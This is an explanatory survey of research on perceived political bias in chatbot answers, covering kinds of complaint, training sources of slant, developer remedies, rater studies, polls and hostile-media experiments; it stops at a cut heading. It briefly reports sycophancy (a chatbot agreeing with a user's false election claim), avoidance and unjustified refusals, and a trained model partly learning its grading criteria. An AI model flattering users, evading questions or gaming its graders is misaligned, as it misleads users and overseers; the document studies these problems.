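# Perceived political bias in chatbot answers and demands to suppress them

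## What a complaint of political bias claims, and what can be done to an answer

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok answers using a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People ask these chatbots political questions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible voters in the United Kingdom may have used one to inform their choice at an election. Some users believe that an answer favoured one party or treated a politician unfairly. Some of them, along with officials and people named in the answers, then ask the developer to change the answer, block it or train the model not to give it.

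"Bias" is a looser term than political slant, which is a systematic tilt of answers towards one party, group or ideology. "Systematic" matters because a model picks its words partly by chance. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could be neutral on average and still give a biased answer on a particular occasion. A single lopsided reply is therefore weak evidence of slant, even if the complaint about that reply is fair.

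### Four complaints

Consider two questions that a user might ask: should voters have to show identification, and who won the 2020 US presidential election?

A user may complain that an answer is false. If a chatbot says Donald Trump won the 2020 presidential election, the certified results settle the complaint, because they show that Joe Biden won. Nothing settles the voter-ID question in that way, but an answer can still get its factual parts wrong, such as how many eligible citizens lack an accepted document or how often anyone votes under another person's name.

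Someone else may accept every fact in an answer and still object that it gives only one side of a question of values. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a reply about the death penalty from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The reply argued for abolition on the ground that execution leaves no second chance, and it did not mention victims' families or deterrence. American raters saw it as left-leaning. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) calls this fault "asymmetric coverage" and applies the term only to questions with several legitimate viewpoints where the user has not asked for a single side. By that standard, a user who requests a speech in favour of voter ID could not complain that the speech is one-sided.

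Unequal treatment is harder to spot because seeing it requires comparing two answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then to criticise Islam. The model gave a long list of harms for Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering instead to discuss particular doctrines and practices, which it carefully distinguished from ordinary Muslims. Phan and colleagues argue that each such choice is defensible by itself and that the bias shows only in aggregate. A model that was equally harsh about both religions would not be biased in their sense. The opposite of this bias is usually called even-handedness, which means giving requests from opposing sides equally helpful, detailed and well-supported answers.

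The same complaint can concern individuals. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a geometry proof that should get the same mark whether it is submitted under the name Mike or Maria (OpenAI, 2025). Political cases are rarely matched so closely. Phan and colleagues pair Obama with Reagan, and gun control with Second Amendment rights, but a reader who thinks the two presidents' records deserve different verdicts will not accept identical treatment as fair.

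Finally, an answer can be accurate and unwelcome. If a user is convinced that Trump won in 2020 and reads that Biden did, that is a contradicting answer, one that conflicts with what the user believes or wishes to have said. The user's complaint may use exactly the same words as the others ("this thing is biased"), which is a large part of why the subject is confusing. OpenAI's test draws a usable line. It lets a model contradict the user on facts but penalises language that dismisses the user's viewpoint in political terms "beyond factual disagreement", for instance by putting the user's phrase in scare quotes.

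### What "neutral" asks for

A neutral answer about who won the 2020 presidential election follows the evidence, regardless of who dislikes the result. Giving Trump's claim of victory equal standing would be false balance, which misleads users by presenting a settled factual matter as if both sides were equally supported. On whether voters should have to show ID, a neutral answer gives the best case for each side without a verdict, because treating the question as settled would be preaching to users.

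In rough terms, OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec told its models to favour the positions with the strongest evidence on factual questions, and to give context without taking a stance on moral ones, such as whether euthanasia should be legal. It made exceptions for slavery and genocide, which models should plainly call wrong, and warned against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. That text is no longer in force. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the rules around five values, though the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

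A rule like this helps only after someone has sorted the matters of record in a question from the matters of judgement, and people often fight over how to sort them. To answer "Was the 2020 election fair?" neutrally, a chatbot has to separate whether fraud changed the result, which is a matter of record, from whether that year's voting rules were good, which is a matter of judgement.

Even on a pure question of values, neutrality can mean several things. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) adopts his conclusion that nobody can satisfy all three at once. A developer might apply the same rules to both sides of the voter-ID debate and intend no advantage to either, and the answer might still move more readers one way than the other, perhaps because one argument was new to most of them. Fisher and colleagues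 add that the moderate position is itself a position, and that silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and don't conclude that developers should give up on it. That seems right, but it means that every answer is non-neutral to some extent, so a lack of neutrality can't by itself justify removing one.

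### Where a slant can enter

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, a stage called pretraining, before making any finer adjustments. Ceron and colleagues sampled six datasets used to train three openly documented models and used other language models to label each document's political leaning. Most documents had none. Among those that did, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. The researchers then tested the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. The models' positions on eight policy issues correlated strongly with those in their training data, at 0.88 on average. However, each correlation rests on only eight points, and Ceron and colleagues say they have shown association, not cause.

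After pretraining, developers use example conversations and human ratings to turn the raw model into a usable assistant, a stage called post-training. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second program (a "reward model") learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' tastes and the developer's instructions to them can both influence the chatbot's answers.

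Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that this later stage is the one that matters, at least for attitudes to countries. They described clashes between two countries to seven small open models, each in its raw and finished form, and made the model choose which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to indifferent about China in its raw form, but its finished form favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction one would expect from the maker's home country or region, though with so few models this could easily be luck. Bladon and Bent also concede that the raw models may have leanings that a forced choice does not bring out.

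These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Favouring a country in a border dispute differs from favouring a welfare state, and Ceron and colleagues also found that the post-training data they examined, while less political overall, was more lopsided than any of the pretraining sets. The two stages are also not independent. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on identical human preferences. When they scored answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma rated variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama rated variants of "Freedom" highest. Neither word is a party position, but a reward model, which is supposed to stand in for human raters, evidently also reflects some values from the model it was built on.

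Other influences act after training. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, can tilt every answer in a product. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a company building on OpenAI's models could instruct one to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the end user might not know. Many chatbots also search the web and write from the pages they retrieve, so a slant can come from the choice of sources. OpenAI left web search out of its bias test because separate systems handle retrieval and source selection, so a good score on that test is weak evidence about answers built on search results. Finally, an output filter, a program that checks a reply before the user sees it, can slant a product even if the model is not slanted, for example by blocking jokes about one party more often than jokes about the other.

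*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that a raw model mirrors the patterns of its training text, and that engineers have to build in accuracy and neutrality. The training-data findings support at least the claim about neutrality, since a model without the later adjustments would still have leanings from that text.

### What a developer can do after a complaint

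A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so unless it posts in public, there is no stored answer that someone can edit or take down. To stop a disputed answer from appearing, a developer must change something that produces answers, and the change usually affects many others besides the one that caused offence. The table lists the steps from mildest to strongest. Suppression means any step that stops an answer from being given or seen.

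| Step | What it changes | Reach | Suppression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact | Replaces a wrong statement | One answer, unless the developer also fixes the cause | No |
| Add sources or other views | Leaves the answer and puts more beside it | One answer or a whole topic | No |
| Hedge | Adds doubt or qualifications | One answer or a whole topic | No, though the answer may become hard to find |
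| Refuse | The chatbot declines to answer | One question or a whole topic | Yes |
| Delete a published post | Removes a public reply from view | One answer | Yes |
| Change the system prompt | Alters the standing instructions | All later answers in that product | Only if the new instructions block an answer |
| Retrain | Alters the model itself | All later answers from the new version | Only if the aim is to remove an answer |
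| Withdraw the model | Ends access to it | Every answer, political or not | Yes |

Some steps overlap in practice. A filter that replaces every reply on a topic with a stock apology has the same effect as a refusal. Fisher and colleagues also describe "avoidance", in which the model responds with something related instead of answering. For example, a model asked what share of a budget should go to schools might state the ages at which children attend them. Avoidance also counts as suppression because the user gets no answer, and it is harder to notice than an open refusal.

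The right remedy depends on the complaint. A developer can correct a false answer, or add missing views to a one-sided answer on voter ID. The developer has to fix unequal treatment across many answers, because the fault isn't in any single reply. If an answer is accurate but unwelcome, the developer can add sources or soften the tone, but any change that would fully satisfy the user would make the product less accurate or less informative. Refusal is also an awkward remedy because OpenAI counts unjustified political refusals as a kind of bias. Every option, including leaving the answer alone, has drawbacks.

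Retraining need not suppress anything. Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about a thousand prompts, rewarding it for framing opposing topics symmetrically and for actually helping with each request. Its symmetry score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. They needed both rewards because rewarding symmetry alone pushes a model towards hedging and refusing everyone equally, while rewarding helpfulness alone teaches it to adopt whatever slant the prompt invites. Some of the gain probably comes from the model learning the grading criteria, because Phan and colleagues used the same list of manipulative techniques to train and grade it, though they also report improvement on outside tests.

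### Perceived slant, measured slant and error

Perceived slant, measured slant and factual error are three different quantities, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others.

Perceived slant is the political bias that human readers report seeing in an answer, whatever its cause. It depends on the reader as well as the text. Committed partisans tend to see balanced coverage as biased against their side (the hostile media effect). *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) found that liberal and conservative readers detected biased wording in news sentences less accurately when the statement matched their own politics. A chatbot can also lower perceived slant through sycophancy, which means fitting its answers to the views it attributes to the user. A user who believes that Trump won the 2020 election has no reason to complain if the chatbot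 agrees, even though the answer is false.

An output test measures slant by putting fixed political questions to a model and scoring the answers. This removes the influence of an individual reader's mood, but the results depend on the test designer's choices. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire with their choices on ballot votes and found that the measured bias depended on which one was used.

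A factual error can look like political bias. *Polistemics* (2026) tested models as go-betweens for political information in Germany and the Netherlands. With good information, every German party scored between 94% and 99%. With imperfect information, gaps opened between the parties. The largest was with Qwen, where the left-wing party Die Linke scored 28 points below the others. A supporter of Die Linke might call that partisan, but the gaps came mostly from unfaithful or badly calibrated answers, and failures of impartiality contributed little.

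Removing errors does not remove slant either. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on popular datasets of true and false statements and found that these models tended to lean left. They leave open whether this reflects the choice of statements in those datasets or something about truth and politics more generally. Either way, a developer who trains for accuracy could end up with a model that makes fewer mistakes but scores worse on a test of slant.

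## Surveys and rating studies of how users judge chatbot answers

In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University measured perceived slant by asking people to judge chatbot answers. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to 10,007 people in the United States. Each person made 18 judgements, for a total of 180,126.

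Earlier researchers had mostly given models political quizzes. Hall told Harrison that such quizzes don't resemble the way people use chatbots, so he and his colleagues used questions that a user might plausibly type and added some that respondents said they would ask. The topics included gun control, school vouchers, birthright citizenship and defunding the police. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) quotes two of the questions: whether to raise the federal minimum wage significantly or keep it where it is, and whether or not to enact additional tariffs. Because each question names both options, it doesn't indicate which answer the user would like.

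### From judgements to a slant score

Each respondent compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. As Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, respondents said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. The researchers averaged these ratings to get a score for each model. Negative scores meant a slant towards the Democrats.

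In an invented example, 100 people judge one model's answer about tariffs. Thirty see a slant towards the Democrats, 13 see one towards the Republicans, and 57 see none. Coding a Democratic slant as −1, a Republican slant as +1 and no slant as 0 gives a score of (−30 + 13) / 100 = −0.17. This is the simplest coding that fits the researchers' description.

OpenAI's o3 model averaged −0.17 across all the topics, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02. On the coding above, a score of −0.17 could also come from 17 people who saw a Democratic slant and 83 who saw none. An answer that divided its readers could therefore get the same score as one that bothered few of them. An average near zero can likewise result from two groups seeing opposite slants. Ratings also depend on which answers are paired, because a mildly left-leaning answer may look neutral beside a strident one.

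### What the respondents saw

On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning. Harrison reports that this was true of both Republicans and Democrats.

Perceived slant differed considerably between models. Respondents saw o3's answers as left-leaning on 27 topics and unslanted on three, according to Fox Business. They saw Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers as unslanted on 21 topics, left-leaning on six and right-leaning on three. When the researchers grouped the models by company, OpenAI's had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased output, came second. The averages for Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

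Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. This is hard to reconcile with the neutral averages for Google and DeepSeek, but it probably means only that most of the party averages fell to the left of zero, in some cases by very little.

Many Democrats agreed with Republicans that the answers leaned left. The hostile media effect alone can't explain this, because it would have led Democrats to see a right-wing slant in the same answers. The remaining gap between the parties could come from Republicans being quick to see hostility or from Democrats being slow to notice favouritism, and the ratings can't separate the two.

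Hall and his colleagues later ran another round on the major models released by late summer 2025. Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that respondents rated every model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and xAI's Grok as the most left-leaning. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five models. Respondents found some right-leaning answers too, such as one on the death penalty from Amazon's Nova, which they rated as fairly right-slanted.

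The Grok result surprised people because Musk is well known for complaining about "woke" AI. If the later round hid the models' names, as the original study did, respondents can't have been reacting to Musk's reputation. A June 2026 *Washington Post* test on the same questions, reprinted in Jewish World Review as *AI politically biased*, also found that Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often on average.

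### Do raters mistake facts for slant?

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall do not believe that respondents saw answers as left-leaning merely because the answers were accurate and Democrats happen to say the same things, though that is possible. They point out that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle, and that Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant across many topics.

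The argument about values works well for the death penalty, where two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. It works less well for tariffs or the minimum wage, because a chatbot can hardly discuss either without making claims about prices or jobs, and a reader may be reacting to those claims.

The agreement between parties rules out only the possibility that the result comes from Republicans rejecting facts they dislike. Members of both parties might also label a claim left-leaning because Democrats typically make it, whether or not it is true. A Democrat could fully believe that human activity is warming the climate and still label an answer that says so as left-leaning. The agreement therefore makes it unlikely that facts mistaken for bias explain the whole result, but they could still explain part of it.

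A direct test would vary the accuracy of answers separately from their slant. Hall told Harrison that the team planned to study questions on which the facts are clear, and that a just-the-facts tone might itself come across as biased. He also conceded the method's main limit, that users may see a factually wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted. He said some matters of fact or principle "may need to outweigh perceptions of slant". Developers therefore can't determine from a slant score whether a disputed answer should be corrected.

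### Telling a model to be neutral

The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance and had respondents judge the new answers. The models became more likely to use words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". Google's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both positions and noted that the states remain divided.

Respondents saw less slant in the more neutral answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports that the improvement was greatest among Republicans and announces a public website where anyone can explore the ratings and download the data. Harrison reports that users also trusted these answers more and were more willing to consider using the model that produced them. The researchers themselves describe the effect on use more cautiously, as a modest rise in interest among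 Republican users.

The instruction led the models to make at least two changes at once, adding both opposing arguments and hedging words. If the hedging caused most of the reduction in perceived slant, a developer could make a model seem less biased by adding phrases like "this is a complex issue" to otherwise unchanged answers. The published results don't establish which change was responsible.

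Nor can a developer easily hand the checking over to a model. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could write more neutrally on request but could not judge bias the way the respondents did. For the same reason Hall objects to the tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models as graders. (Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, another developer, on matters unrelated to this research.)

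Too much neutrality also causes problems. Hall recalls that in February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's meme tweets had done more harm to society, and Gemini left the question to personal judgement. Google soon fixed that answer. Hall also grants that neutrality can favour the status quo, which some users would reasonably call a slant.

### Approval from people who disagree

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether people on opposite sides of an issue could approve of the same answer, rather than which way answers slanted. They chose 20 values-based American issues, such as abortion and gun control, and took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and others openly partisan. Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues, read one answer on each and rated it without knowing which model had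 written it.

Five models answered every question as they normally would. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also wrote separate answers arguing for each side, and a "balanced" answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. The table shows average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", on a scale where 0 means strong disagreement, 0.75 means agreement and 1 means strong agreement. The two sides are people's positions on each issue, not their party.

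| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Stray and colleagues define the neutral answer as the one with "maximum equal approval". They first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier. From these, they choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores, |s₁ − s₂|. Without the first step, an answer that both sides disliked equally would count as perfectly neutral. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17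 of the 20 issues and was the final choice for 12.

In the two GPT rows, moving from the default to the balanced answer raised approval by 0.08 on the conservative side and lowered it by 0.03 on the liberal side. This fits the earlier finding that a neutrality instruction mainly wins over Republicans.

Stray and colleagues' results for Grok differ considerably from those in Hall's later round. Grok had almost equal approval from the two sides, though it remained after the discarding step on only one issue in 20. This is partly because its leans cancelled out. The liberal side liked its answers better on abortion and affirmative action, and the conservative side liked them better on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Stray and colleagues also tested a newer version, Grok 4.1, and measured approval rather than perceived slant. The two findings are compatible, but quoting only one would give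 a misleading picture of Grok.

The studies conflict more sharply over which answers people like. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than slanted ones, and he concludes that Americans don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics. Yet in the newer study, by Stray and colleagues, participants gave the highest approval to answers that argued their own side. The most likely reason is that the studies identified slant differently. Hall sorted answers by the slant that raters saw in them, and a reader who agrees with an answer may both rate it highly and fail to notice its slant. Stray and colleagues set the slant beforehand by telling the model which side to argue.

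Stray and colleagues found that participants rated an answer arguing only their own side as about as fair as a balanced one, with an average difference of at most 2%. Ratings of approval, bias and fairness were also so closely correlated that the researchers treat them as measures of a single underlying attitude. These results hint that a user who calls an answer biased may, at least sometimes, mean little more than "I don't like it".

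Approval of balanced answers was on average less than 10% lower than approval of answers that took the participant's side. But it fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion, and by 14% among liberals on moving money away from the police. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

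Participants also gave significantly lower approval to the model's answers to charged partisan questions than to its answers to neutral ones. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall avoided leading questions, so the ratings may not capture some of what irritates people in ordinary use.

### What the opinion polls ask

The raters in these studies judged particular answers that researchers showed them. Opinion polls could show what people think of chatbots in general, but pollsters have mostly asked about trust and use, and seldom about whether chatbots lean left or right.

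The closest recent question comes from a June 2026 poll of 2,585 respondents that Noble Predictive Insights ran for the news service The Center Square. According to 660 AM The Answer's *Poll* (2026), 57% of American voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events, including 28% who did not trust it at all. The question combines accuracy with bias, so a voter who fears invented facts would give the same answer as one who thinks chatbots are "woke", and the 57% therefore doesn't measure how many voters see political slant.

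Surveys show little sign that Republicans are warier of chatbots than Democrats are, even if they see more slant in the answers in side-by-side tests. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 American adults, 63% were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate in the midterm elections. The share was 59% among Republicans, 63% among Democrats and 67% among independents, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance in such a sample. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 17% of those voting Republican and 15% of those voting Democratic were likely to use a chatbot.

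Many people who answer such polls have little relevant experience. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and 56% of Verasight's respondents never use them to learn about politics. People who do use chatbots may be more trusting. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, cites interviews from October 2025 in which the research organisation CNTI found that users generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media. The group infers that users don't recognise the slant in what they read. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that people chatting at home see only one answer and aren't asked whether it is biased. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's respondents readily saw slant when they were shown two answers and asked about bias.

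All of these polls are American. No comparable figures exist on how many people in other countries think chatbots are politically biased, and the large international survey on AI and speech covers a different question.

### What people want chatbots to leave out

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, ran a survey in 33 countries in October 2024. Latham puts the sample at more than 52,000 people. Respondents strongly supported restrictions on generative AI by both governments and technology companies. They were stricter about AI than about social media, for which larger shares wanted no regulation or wanted to leave regulation to the companies.

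The think tank's executive director gives more detail in *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, an article for FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Support for deepfakes of politicians (realistic but fabricated images or recordings) did not exceed 38% in any country, and was 21.5% in the United States, according to Reason. The director opposes such restrictions, so the figures weaken his case, which is some reason to believe them.

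The survey questions were about political deepfakes, not chatbots' descriptions of politicians, so these figures don't show that respondents want political answers suppressed. A person can want to ban deepfakes of a senator, which are forgeries that someone asks a machine to make, and still expect a chatbot to describe the senator's voting record frankly, even when the record is embarrassing.

Americans are divided on political speech more generally. In a FIRE poll of May 2025, 47% prioritized protecting free speech in politics, even if that allowed some deceptive content, while 41% prioritized protecting people from misinformation. In the same poll, 69% were at least moderately concerned that the government might use rules on AI to silence criticism of elected officials. Some of the people who prioritized protection from misinformation must therefore have shared this concern.

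The written comments that Stray and colleagues collected are more relevant to whether users want answers suppressed, because those participants had just read a political answer. Only 8% of the ratings were very low, and the people who gave them complained of one-sided arguments, boilerplate, oversimplification and answers that ignored their own view. Those who disliked a balanced answer were more likely to complain that it pretended there were two sides, and the participant who saw no second side to school vouchers presumably wanted the opposing paragraph removed. But giving an answer a low rating on a five-point scale is very different from asking a company to block it for everyone. Some participants praised answers because the model had engaged with a controversial subject instead of refusing.

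There is therefore very little evidence about what ordinary users want suppressed. None of these researchers asked people who had just read an answer they disliked whether the developer should correct it, add another view or stop the chatbot from giving it. Officials and company owners who want an answer changed often leave a public record in letters, orders and posts, but most users do no more than click a thumbs-down button. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business that such a click doesn't show whether the user's objection was related to slant.

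## Experiments on why an answer seems biased and what follows

When a reader calls an answer biased, the cause may lie in the answer, in the reader or in something the reader has heard about the chatbot. Experimenters can separate these causes by showing the same text to people who disagree about its subject, or by keeping the text the same and changing what people believe about its author.

### The hostile media effect

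In September 1982 militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, and American television news reported at length on how far Israel was responsible. Vallone, Ross and Lepper, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), showed 36 minutes of these reports to 144 students at Stanford University. Sixty-eight described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. The table gives their average judgements.

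| Judgement | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = strongly biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = strongly biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the same programmes favoured the other side, a pattern called the hostile media effect. Each side also inferred that the editors personally held views opposed to its own.

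Vallone and colleagues identified two causes. First, people apply different standards. Someone who believes that nearly all the good evidence supports one side will think it unfair for a programme to weigh the sides equally, even if they agree with the other side about what it contained. Second, people notice or remember different things, as the students' counts of favourable and unfavourable references show. The two sides still disagreed strongly about fairness after the researchers adjusted statistically for the students' differing accounts of the content, so both causes seem to contribute.

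A chatbot user can scroll up and reread an answer, which should limit the effect of memory. But rereading won't help someone who thinks a fair answer would exclude the other side's views.

Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the conflict saw more bias against their side (correlations of 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab students). Vallone and colleagues suggest that people who know a dispute well can think of more facts that a programme left out. A complaint of bias may therefore point to a real omission, and it isn't a sign of ignorance.

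The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said that the media had generally been fair. Among those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate specific articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these supporters had strong feelings about either man, and the election was over. Someone who idly asks a chatbot about tariffs is probably more like them than like the Stanford students, some of whom belonged to pro-Arab or pro-Israeli associations.

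The neutral students' ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, but Vallone and colleagues advise against concluding from this that the coverage was hostile to Israel. American "neutrals" may have been more pro-Israeli than they realised, and the better-informed neutrals gave ratings midway between the two sides. The experiment shows that the two sides can't both have been right about the direction of the bias, but without an independent measure of fairness it can't show which of them was wrong.

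### Absolute and relative forms

Researchers sometimes call this disagreement about direction the absolute form of the effect, which assumes roughly balanced coverage. Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, describe a relative form, which applies to slanted coverage. Both sides may agree on which way it leans, but the side it favours sees less bias than the side it opposes.

Let s be the real slant of an answer, with negative numbers for a slant towards the Democrats. Suppose Republicans see the answer as further left than it is by an amount a, and Democrats see it as further right by an amount b. Republicans then report s − a and Democrats report s + b. These reports have opposite signs when s is near zero, which is the absolute form, and the same sign when s is far enough from zero, which is the relative form.

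The chatbot ratings in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study fit the relative pattern, since Republicans and Democrats both placed most models left of centre and Republicans placed them further left. Subtracting one party's report from the other's gives a + b, the total disagreement, but we can't work out the actual slant, s, from the two reports alone. Democrats would report a left slant where none exists only if b were negative, which could happen if they mistook facts for slant.

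### When the author is a machine

The supposed author of a text affects how hostile it seems. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) describes an experiment by Gunther and Liebhart in which partisans saw strong hostile bias in an article about genetically modified food if they thought a journalist had written it. The effect disappeared when they thought a student had written the same article. Text attributed to a machine might also seem less hostile, because many people assume that machines have no politics. Communication researchers call this assumption the machine heuristic.

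*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* reports two experiments with 1,197 Americans in all. Everyone read the same article on gun regulation, supposedly from *USA Today*, with balanced arguments for and against. The byline credited a journalist, an AI or both. In both experiments, readers saw less hostile bias when the byline credited the AI alone. Crediting both the journalist and the AI made little difference.

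The AI byline helped only among people with negative or moderate attitudes to AI, although the researchers had expected the largest benefit among people who already liked it. This is hard to reconcile with the machine heuristic, since people who think well of AI should be the most ready to believe that it is objective. The byline's advantage also may not have lasted, because the experiments took place in September and November 2022, when hardly anyone had used ChatGPT and few politicians were calling chatbots "woke".

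Jia and Liu's results are less encouraging for machine authorship. In January 2021 they had 511 Americans read headlines about Donald Trump, which a program had rewritten to be favourable, neutral or unfavourable. The byline named a human, an algorithm or an algorithm with human help. The relative hostile media effect appeared with all three bylines, and readers found the human author more credible. Some headlines were slightly ungrammatical, which probably made them harder to judge as ordinary news. Still, a machine byline evidently did not stop Trump's supporters and opponents from disagreeing about bias.

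These experiments concern articles and headlines, which readers can't question. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) studies chatbots, using an experiment in China on climate misinformation with a geopolitical angle. It compares corrections from a foreign AI with corrections from a domestic one, varies whether they disclose their evidence, and includes a control group. This design can separate distrust of a foreign source from dissatisfaction with an unsupported answer. Developers need to know the difference because adding sources may satisfy a reader who wants proof but not one who distrusts the chatbot's country of origin.

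### Telling people that ChatGPT is against them

President Trump and Elon Musk have accused AI of being "woke". DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how accusations of partisan bias affect a conversation with a chatbot. In December 2025 and January 2026 they studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six economic beliefs that conflict with the consensus among orthodox academic economists. These included the beliefs that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that a job for an immigrant means one less for a citizen.

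Respondents rated their agreement with one such belief, had a three-round conversation about it with ChatGPT, and rated it again on a scale from 0 to 4. The model, GPT-4.1, had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly divided respondents into four groups:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
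- The "undirected" group read that no AI system is perfectly neutral, although developers try to reduce bias.
- The "light" group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Republicans read about progressive websites and academic sources, and Democrats read about cable news and conservative websites.
- The "strong" group read a similar warning with facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. Republicans learned that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler. Democrats learned that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

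Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points in the control group and 0.86 points after the strong warning. The strong warning therefore reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the light warning reduced it by 23% (9% to 35%). DiGiuseppe and Robison also counted full reversals, in which a respondent either switched to the economists' statement or no longer agreed with the original belief at all. Full reversals occurred in 34.4% of the control group and 22.1% of the strong-warning group.

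The undirected message had no detectable effect. Respondents evidently didn't mind being told that the chatbot was imperfect, but they discounted what it said when they thought it favoured the other party. Even then, the chatbot kept nearly three quarters of its persuasive effect.

In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Both partisan warnings raised that belief in both parties, enough that the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. DiGiuseppe and Robison had thus given opposite accounts of the same model, and some respondents believed each one. The loss of persuasion also did not differ significantly between parties, or between strong and weak partisans. It appeared whether or not the respondent's own party tends to favour the mistaken belief.

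### Argument, not disengagement

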